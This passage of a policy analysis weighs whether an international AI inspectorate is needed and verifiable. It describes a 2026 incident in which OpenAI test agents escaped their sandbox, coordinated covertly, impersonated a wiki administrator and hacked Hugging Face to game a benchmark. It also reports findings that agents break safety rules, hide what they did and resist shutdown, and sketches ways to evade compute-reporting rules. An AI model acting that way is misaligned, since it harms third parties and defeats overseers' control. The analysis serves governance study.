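These measures contradict the argument from growth. Trump told the Assembly that "we will only encourage" superintelligence, yet his Commerce Department had kept two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks. The measures do not necessarily contradict his disbelief in an AI takeover, since officials may have been worried about hackers or foreign governments misusing the models. Nor do they conflict with the argument from sovereignty, because an American department was giving orders to an American company.

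After Amodei's essay on pacing, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, Roytburg reported. In the same post, which named Amodei, Trump wrote that his administration already had great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. At the UN General Assembly, he said the Justice Department was watching the technology closely and that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to".

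A government can also use such power for purposes other than safety. Roytburg noted that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. An international inspectorate with published rules would give companies some protection against such pressure, although they have not made this argument at the UN.

The administration seems to want to keep decisions about AI with the president and federal agencies, free of outside rules or even outside advice. Opposition to foreign control alone would explain most of its record, including its partnership with Britain on AI defence and its signature on the voluntary declaration in New Delhi. But it would not explain the administration's vote against the Scientific Panel's members, who have no control over anyone, or its efforts to block AI laws passed by American states.

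The domestic tests could still be useful one day to an international agency that certifies national regulators, as Trager and colleagues proposed, because it would now have something to check in the United States. But in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, and outsiders cannot judge a system they know little about. Axios (2025) had already pointed out that the American position may leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to respond if AI causes a disaster.

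### Dissent in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly disagreed with the administration about national rules. Their largest break with it was the Senate's 2025 vote to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced a bill that September for a temporary ban, Common Dreams reported.

In the same month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory tests for advanced models. Developers would have had to join an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, which also runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and could have faced fines of $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. The bill would have given national inspectors the firm legal right of access that they lack under the voluntary framework, but would not have extended it to foreign inspectors.

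No proposal for the United States to join an international AI inspectorate appears to have reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. A treaty creating one would need approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, four years after the United States signed it. It attached a condition that inspectors could not take samples out of the country for analysis. The Senate would probably want similar protection for AI, such as a rule that model weights must never leave American premises.

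The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 had not visibly changed American policy by early December. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and the administration does not appear to have softened its opposition to global oversight. Congress could not make Trump negotiate an agency even if it wanted one, because the president conducts treaty talks. But it could make testing compulsory and require the government to publish the results, which would give other countries more information than they have now.

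### What stayed the same

Biden and Trump disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how useful the UN could be, but they were much closer on who should have power over American companies.

| | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | Never proposed them | Rejects global control of AI |
| UN bodies | Called new ones premature, then accepted a panel and a dialogue | Let the founding resolution pass, then voted against the Panel's members |
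| Tests of American models | Voluntary agreements, with compulsory reports on the largest training runs | Voluntary early access, with export controls as a threat |
| Advanced chips | Limits on China and conditions for many other buyers | Limits on China, with exceptions, and conditions for some other buyers |
| Catastrophic risk | Accepted that frontier AI could cause it | Dismisses existential risk but tests for threats to national security |

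The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and continued to attach conditions to chip exports. Trump repealed Biden's export tiers, which Kratsios told his Indian hosts had put India in a "supposed second tier". But the Commerce Department required companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to meet security and reporting rules when it approved large chip sales to them in November 2025. Both administrations were willing to check how foreigners used American technology, but neither offered foreigners a reciprocal right.

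Trump's departure would therefore remove the loudest objection to an agency, but it would not produce American support for one. A successor who shared Biden's view of the danger would still have to offer international inspectors access to American laboratories, which Biden never did.

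## Is the danger serious enough to justify inspections?

Like Biden and Trump, most people who argue about whether to create an agency disagree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2024 the UN advisory body listed developments that should prompt states to reconsider such an agency. Less than two years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, and both sides now cite the incident as evidence.

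### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such tests help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In this test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It relied on a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet.

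The agents that did most of the damage used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, then looked for answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might have some and broke in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them.

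Nobody told the agents to break in, and doing so did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Some agents refused to take part in the break-in, and one called it "clearly unethical".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and going online without permission |
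| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline; testing resumes two days later |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests |
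| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) gave only preliminary findings, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure to disclose more. In its August account, OpenAI admitted that it should have acted on some of the early signs. The account came out alongside an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold.

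### What the Scientific Panel concluded

The UN's Scientific Panel published its first report at the start of July, a few days before the break-in. The report says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking and that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It also says that some systems violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. When the report came out, OpenAI's staff had known for about five weeks that agents were getting online without permission, but the company had not told the public. The advisory body had expected scientific assessments to prevent surprises, but the Panel had no way to learn of the most relevant evidence.

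The Panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Yoshua Bengio on three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

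The Panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. A company can fix a flawed sandbox in weeks, but if training produces these goals, more capable agents may find ways around the fix.

The Panel was much surer about what had happened than about what would follow, and it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur. But it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring, saying that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. Its co-chairs have been blunter. Maria Ressa said at the launch of the July report that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", according to UN News' *'The science is here'*.

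### Have the advisory body's conditions been met?

The advisory body thought a stronger institution might become necessary if AI's risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The risks do look more serious now. In 2024, the experts the body surveyed said AI systems acting on their own were among the risks that worried them least. Two years later, such systems had broken into a company.

It is harder to judge how concentrated the danger is. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so inspectors would have few places to watch. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon. The danger may be concentrated for only a few years, which is a reason to set up an agency quickly but also to doubt that it would open in time.

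One of the three specific thresholds, the prospect of AI that nobody can control, has been met on any ordinary reading. OpenAI itself writes that its models are reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". OpenAI shut down the research model in the July incident, so the incident did not show that AI is already uncontrollable, but the threshold requires only a prospect. The UN advisers also suggested in a footnote that governments might debate a ban on developing uncontrollable or uncontainable systems. Such a ban would give inspectors a rule to check compliance with, but the first Global Dialogue did not produce one.

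The threshold for untraceable systems has not been met. OpenAI's agents were in a test, not deployed, and the two companies traced them within four days of Hugging Face's announcement by comparing stolen login details. But tracing them depended on OpenAI's records and its willingness to share them. If the developer had kept poor records or denied involvement, Hugging Face might not have been able to identify the attacker.

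Whether AI shows signs of superintelligence depends on what counts as a sign. The Panel reported in July that AI could reason at an expert level in mathematics but had weaknesses in reliability and in long, complex projects. AI has been improving so fast that this list is a poor guide to what it can do in December. Amodei and Britain's AI Security Institute both warned in the autumn that AI now helps to build its successors, which is a more telling sign. This threshold has arguably been met too, though governments could dispute that for years.

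By September 2026, states had at least one of the reasons the advisory body gave for starting a formal process, but they do not appear to have started one. Even if governments had decided to create an agency that month, its inspectors could not have expected to start work before late 2029, by the body's estimate. But crossing a threshold was only supposed to make states reconsider, and they could still conclude that something other than an agency would work better.

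### The case against alarm

Huang and Trump dismiss the risk of extinction outright, but there are more careful reasons to doubt the danger. The Hugging Face breach did little damage. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, says that Hugging Face found its public models and software unaltered, and that the agents saw only five customer datasets. It adds that the agents' methods were largely familiar from attacks by people. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he also called it an "inflection point" because failed tests can now harm real systems.

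The agents' aim was harmless too. Fortune (2026) stressed that they were only trying to pass a test. But that does not address the Panel's worry, which is that an agent with a harmless task will use harmful means.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make the most developed case against the Panel. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving it a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They object to describing agents as if they had motives, because the agents' notes are only plausible text. They think the Panel has presented a company's misconduct as a technical mystery, and that making the company liable for the harm would be a sufficient response.

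OpenAI's findings support both sides. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That suggests the test conditions mattered a great deal, as Tucker and his co-authors would expect. But OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during the model's training, which rewarded them. That supports the Panel whether or not agents have motives.

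Liability would work well for an incident of this size, because Hugging Face could sue and OpenAI could pay. According to the Panel's brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm, and some losses could be too large for any single company to cover. Whether liability is enough therefore depends on how bad the worst case is, which the two sides dispute.

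Another objection is that national authorities can handle the problem. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, and the US government had shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model. But Moody (2026) counts three major escapes by AI agents, and the other two involved Europe. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator. In the other, agents created fake human identities while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing their security.

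The Panel concluded that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a good argument for sharing reports across borders, which governments could do without inspectors. The British case should also worry supporters of an agency. The institute does the kind of testing that international inspectors would do, and inspectors who ran dangerous tests could cause an incident themselves.

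### What evidence would change people's minds?

*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, though it accepts that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. Its forecast is about future models, so neither the lack of damage today nor a single break-in is strong evidence either way. Each side needs to say what it would expect to see if it were wrong.

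Sceptics should become more worried if agents broke out with normal safeguards switched on, or did so again after a company had fixed the known faults. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a more capable system would have resisted being turned off. It cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between AI that misbehaves, as in July, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. One clear case of a rogue AI would be very hard to dismiss as poor security.

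People who fear loss of control should worry somewhat less if independent testers tried hard to make each new model break out and kept failing, and if monitoring caught kinds of misbehaviour that its designers had not anticipated. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those tools with hindsight after the break-in. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that companies had tightened containment but that the ability to detect loss of control still lagged.

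It would help to agree, before the next incident, on what such evidence means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). Without a shared scale like this, each side can read the same event as confirming its own view.

A year without reported incidents would be weak evidence that the danger is small. The Panel found that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and companies largely decide which incidents outsiders hear about. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before disclosing it. Even sceptics have reason to want independent access to the laboratories, since it could show that they are right. But national officials could have that access without an international agency.

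### The same danger, different powers

Even if everyone agreed that the July incident was a serious warning, they would still have to decide which power an agency would have needed to prevent it. Several popular proposals would not have prevented it.

Testing before release would have missed the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. An annual visit would almost certainly have missed a break-in that lasted three days. A duty to report incidents might have alerted outsiders to the events of late May, but only if OpenAI had recognised their importance at the time. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the alert of 27 June, but OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the test continue, so an evaluator who disagreed with them would have needed the authority to stop it.

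The incident therefore best supports continuous monitoring by someone who can halt a test. The IAEA does not have that power, and no government has proposed giving it to an international body. A national regulator could be given it instead, possibly sooner.

At a Security Council debate in September 2025, members raised similar concerns about AI but disagreed on whether to govern it centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Greater fear might not bring them closer to agreement. A government that expected a disaster within a year could reasonably put all its effort into controlling its own laboratories, because a treaty would come too late.

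## Could compliance be checked?

A government that is worried about AI may still refuse to restrain its own laboratories if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs. Guterres has asked for common methods of verification, but Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, thinks an inspectorate for AI would be an illusion.

### The doubts of the IAEA's own head

In July 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гендиректор МАГАТЭ Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ*, 2026). He said algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, so nobody could put it all in one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach, with some common criteria and "certain minimum guarantees"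 worked out with the leading companies.

Grossi did not say what the guarantees would contain or who would check them. He wanted to work with AI companies as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The precedent is modest because Russia is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and admits inspectors only under a voluntary offer.

He had explained himself more fully in The Delegates Lounge's *Rafael Grossi* (2026), a podcast interview recorded at the UN on 29 April. Nuclear inspectors, he said, can account for material, calculate a balance and visit facilities, whereas AI is "basically an intangible" and far more a matter of behaviour. He called the idea of an AI inspectorate "a bad illusion" and expected top-down rules to fail unless the companies driving the technology were integral to the effort. He conceded that AI has a physical base, and that the IAEA is the only multilateral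 body to have found an efficient way of checking a highly sophisticated technology.

Grossi said he had given reporters and conference panels the same answer before, although there seems to be no public record of it from 2023 to 2025. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he knows what inspectors need and has no obvious reason to play down his own agency as a model. But his expertise is in nuclear material, and he did not discuss specific methods for monitoring AI chips. In the same interview, he set a stricter standard for Iran, saying that "what you need is an agreement that is verifiable". By that standard, minimum guarantees for AI would need verification too.

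His doubts that inspections can work would matter more if he became Secretary-General, because he would then be responsible for pursuing Guterres's request for independent oversight. Argentina nominated him in late 2025 for the term that begins in January 2027, Dialogue Earth reported. His manifesto, *Renewing the Promise* (Grossi, 2025), sets out five priorities and does not mention AI. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reports that he came second in a November straw poll, with nine countries encouraging him and four discouraging him. It also cites a report that China had ruled him out as too close to Washington. A Chinese veto would end his candidacy.

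### A Russian expert's objection

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, made a similar case in October. He told the news site Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but that a ban would be "practically impossible" to verify technically (Kondratyeva, 2026, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*). He was commenting as an expert, not stating Russian policy.

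Kozyulin's reasons were that states may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has a vast number of users, and that much of it has both civilian and military uses. AI also spreads quickly, he said, and developers can build it into many other systems. He added that the Pentagon's attitude was important, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

Most of these points are about finished models, and he is largely right about those. No inspectorate could follow every copy of a model that people can download. But his points apply much less to monitoring the few enormous projects that train frontier models, except for the one about secrecy, which applies fully.

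Western experts had doubts from the start. Five weeks after OpenAI published its 2023 plan, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the nuclear parallel was distorting the debate about regulation.

### What inspectors could observe

The most thorough reply to the sceptics is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, even against a government determined to cheat, but that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. "Large-scale" here means work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

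The proposal starts from a framework that the IAEA itself uses, but inspectors would account for computing power instead of uranium. Each company or state would declare its large collections of chips and what it had used them for, and inspectors would then check four things.

| What inspectors would check | What they could use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work really took place as described | Repeating random parts of it; records of data passing between chips | A cheat might forge records that pass the test |
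| The resulting model meets the rules | Safety tests on secured machines | Existing tests are limited |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Power meters, network monitors, security features in the chips | Measurements are imprecise, and people can hack chips |
| No large data centres are hidden | Tracking chips from the factory; satellite images; suppliers' records; informants | Many chips are already in use, and owners can scatter them |

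This partly answers Grossi, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they can visit large data centres. But undeclared highly enriched uranium is suspicious wherever inspectors find it, whereas the same chip can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model. Inspectors would therefore have to learn what the chips were being used for, which is the "behavioural" part that worries Grossi.

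Baker and colleagues propose six independent ways to check compliance, so a cheat would have to defeat all six at once. One uses security features inside AI chips to keep a signed record of their work. A second intercepts data passing between chips, and a third takes measurements from outside, such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

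The people who develop AI may be the hardest part to control. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But a secret project could manage with fewer people, and the number needed will fall as AI does more of the work.

Companies and governments also want to know that inspectors will not steal their models. One answer is a sealed computing room that both sides guard. The inspectors' tests run on the company's model inside the room, and little more than "pass" or "fail" comes out. In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute tried a related method that relied on chip security features to run confidential safety tests.

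Hidden sites are a separate problem. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal an extreme example, a data centre built underwater. Baker and colleagues note that a government would probably have to hire one of the few firms that can build these, and that each extra accomplice could become an informant. Training that a developer spreads over many small sites would also be hard to find with satellites and visits, but informants and the tracking of chips from the factory might still reveal it.

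### How long the missing tools might take

Baker and colleagues list the remaining steps in order but give no dates for them in their main text. Researchers would first build and test the tools, then skilled attackers would try to defeat them, and only then would manufacturers mass-produce them.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could probably start within months of an agreement. Sensors and network monitors would take longer, perhaps a few years, which is in line with the UN advisory body's estimate. The most precise sensors would need one device per chip, or millions in total, and the best network monitors would require companies to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

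Security features inside chips would probably take the longest to put in place. Their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after making it. Replacing four million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An agency could wait for companies to replace old chips as they normally would, but it would have weaker evidence in the meantime.

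*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre as time-stamped hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. If inspectors later asked, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method is meant to expose secret work in a known data centre and would not help inspectors find an unknown one.

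Little money has gone into tools for checking compliance. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of monitoring device. They also counted an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware, announced in 2025. These sums are a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI infrastructure, so the lack of tools is weak evidence that nobody can build them.

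### A rule against unreported training runs

Suppose states agree that developers must report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. A company declares a data centre with 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips and says it has used them for the past four months to answer customers' questions, when it has actually used them to train a new model.

An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would do about 10<sup>24</sup> a day. At that rate, the secret run would cross the threshold after about 96 days. It would also use about 40 megawatts of power, as much as a sizeable town.

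Inspectors would first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They would then check the power records, because a training run tends to draw heavy power for weeks, while the power used to answer customers' questions rises and falls with the time of day. Training also makes the chips exchange far more data with one another. Finally, inspectors would ask for records of the work and rerun a random sample of it on their own machines. If answering customers' questions used only a third of the computing, the company would have to account for the rest.

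This would show that the declaration was false or incomplete, though it would not prove that the company had trained a model. Nuclear inspectors also usually detect problems by finding false or incomplete declarations. The agency could then demand an explanation, send more inspectors or report the state.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a harsher remedy. If inspectors could not be confident about what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft also suggests limiting the connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a large model. Such crude rules are much easier to verify than a safety standard, but much more expensive to obey.

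A company might evade the reporting rule by stopping the run just below the threshold and starting "another" from the saved model, so the rule would have to count all the computing that went into a model, including its earlier versions. A bigger problem is that a company with many chips could hide the entire run. If it had 600,000 chips and inspectors could measure their use only to within 5%, the margin of error would be 30,000 chips, which is enough for the run.

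Progress in AI would also weaken the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and that amount falls as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a model as capable as the one in the example would take an eighth as much, far below the reporting threshold. A developer could train it in 96 days on 3,750 of the same chips, or on fewer than 1,900 if new chips were twice as fast. That is close to the smallest project that Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect.

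The agency could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more companies and universities, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could also break an agreement using consumer chips.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing can last indefinitely. They think verification should cover frontier AI, so that governments understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. States could gain more time by restricting chip production, at a high cost. On this view, an agency would be useful even if its rule lasted only a few years, as long as it opened within that time.

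Under a perfect reporting rule, an agency could have learned that OpenAI was training the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, if that model was above the threshold. But even those reports would not have revealed what the agents were doing during the test.

### Which positions depend on the answer

Grossi's case against an inspectorate depends most directly on verification being impossible. If inspectors could reliably tell what large data centres were doing, his only remaining argument would be that he prefers working with companies, which an agency could also do. Kozyulin's argument would still hold against a ban on all dangerous uses of AI, but not against a rule that covered only the largest training runs.

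Better tools would partly change Amodei's position by easing his doubt that anyone could verify what authoritarian countries were doing. They would not solve the problem of how to punish a country that inspectors had caught cheating.

A more accurate power meter would hardly change Trump's objection, because he wants AI to grow free of global control. Huang and LeCun would still think the danger too small to justify an agency.

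Effective verification would make matters worse for some critics. Developing countries that fear a two-tier system would have more to fear from a ban if inspectors could detect every breach, and developers of open models would too if the rules forbade them to publish.

Proposals from supporters of an agency also depend on whether compliance can be checked, some more than others. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal calls on states to explore an institution that could enable verification, but this would do little for rival states unless someone builds the tools. Xinhua reported that in September President Macron called for countries to build "the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few private companies. That would be easier, because auditors can examine a model that a company hands over, or that anyone can download, without searching the world for hidden chips.

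Governments that refuse an agreement on the grounds that compliance can't be verified could test that claim cheaply. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat the proposed verification tools. A government could pay for these and let inspectors try the tools in one of its data centres, without first agreeing to any limit on AI.

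## Could an agency work without the United States or China?

Any government could test inspection tools in one of its own data centres, but few have a site that matters for frontier AI. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and nearly every company that trains models near the frontier is American or Chinese. Either country can also veto any Security Council attempt to impose inspections on it.

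The United States matters more because it has about five times China's share of that computing power. But it is very unlikely to admit inspectors while China refuses them, so if China stayed out, the agency could end up without either country.

Neither the United States nor China controls the whole supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them in California, but TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Countries without frontier developers therefore have some leverage, at least in theory.

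### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to check that either country complied.

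Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda through trade talks. The two countries first discussed AI in their trade consultations in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

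Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September, the day Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

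The United States and China did not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

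Neither the dialogue, which is for talks, nor the channel, which passes on warnings, gives one country a right to inspect anything in the other. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November the two governments had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

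A channel between governments also depends on what companies tell them. OpenAI did not link the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have sent a useful warning before then, and Beijing might have spent a week wondering whether the American government was attacking it. The channel would have been most valuable after 20 July, when Washington could have explained that the attack was an accident, though Beijing would have had to take the explanation on trust.

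It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate meeting on AI.

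Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is much broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement. An inspector could hardly check such a rule, because "involved" might mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button.

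Chips remain the main obstacle to closer relations between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to strain relations.

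### Russia's official position

Russia trains few globally important AI models, but it has a veto in the UN Security Council. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should discuss AI and preferred expert discussions elsewhere. He said no country should apply its AI rules outside its borders, and he opposed supranational bodies to oversee AI. An IAEA-style agency created by treaty would not necessarily be supranational, since states would consent to it.

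Russia's votes have been consistent with that. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which mostly asked governments for their views. Russia has been more willing to join bodies that have no power over it. It nominated an expert to the UN's Scientific Panel and signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

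Russia's diplomats have based their case on sovereignty, whereas Vadim Kozyulin, speaking only as an expert, doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Better inspection tools would not resolve the diplomats' objection, which is to outside authority itself. Russia could stop the Security Council from imposing inspections, but other states could still agree to inspect one another.

### A universal body under the UN

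Guterres supported a UN agency in 2023, and China still says the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said so on 28 September when asked whether talks with Washington were enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But China has not proposed that a UN body should have inspectors.

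If every country joined the agency, companies could not escape its rules by moving elsewhere. Countries that AI could harm but that will never build a frontier model would also have a vote. Universal membership would be difficult to achieve, though. The UN's members have so far agreed only on a panel and a dialogue, and waiting for every country to join a treaty could take decades.

An international body can do useful work without full commitment from the United States or China, as the organisation set up under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has done. Both countries have signed the treaty but never ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they and the rest of a list of 44 named states do. The organisation, based in Vienna, nevertheless runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspected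 test site until the treaty is in force. An AI agency would also find it harder to monitor countries from outside, because an underground explosion can be detected from other countries, whereas satellite images can reveal a data centre but cannot show what it is computing.

If the United States stayed outside a UN agency, the agency would have little power over an American company. It could publish its suspicions, and its members could close their markets to the company if the treaty required them to. An American veto would block sanctions through the Security Council.

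### A coalition that starts without them

No government has formally proposed an inspectorate that would open without both powers. The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September came closest, since neither the United States nor China supported it, as Roytburg noted. But they addressed it to all UN members, so they may not want to go ahead alone. One of them, Canada's Mark Carney, had told the Davos forum in January that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies, but his would have the United States at its centre.

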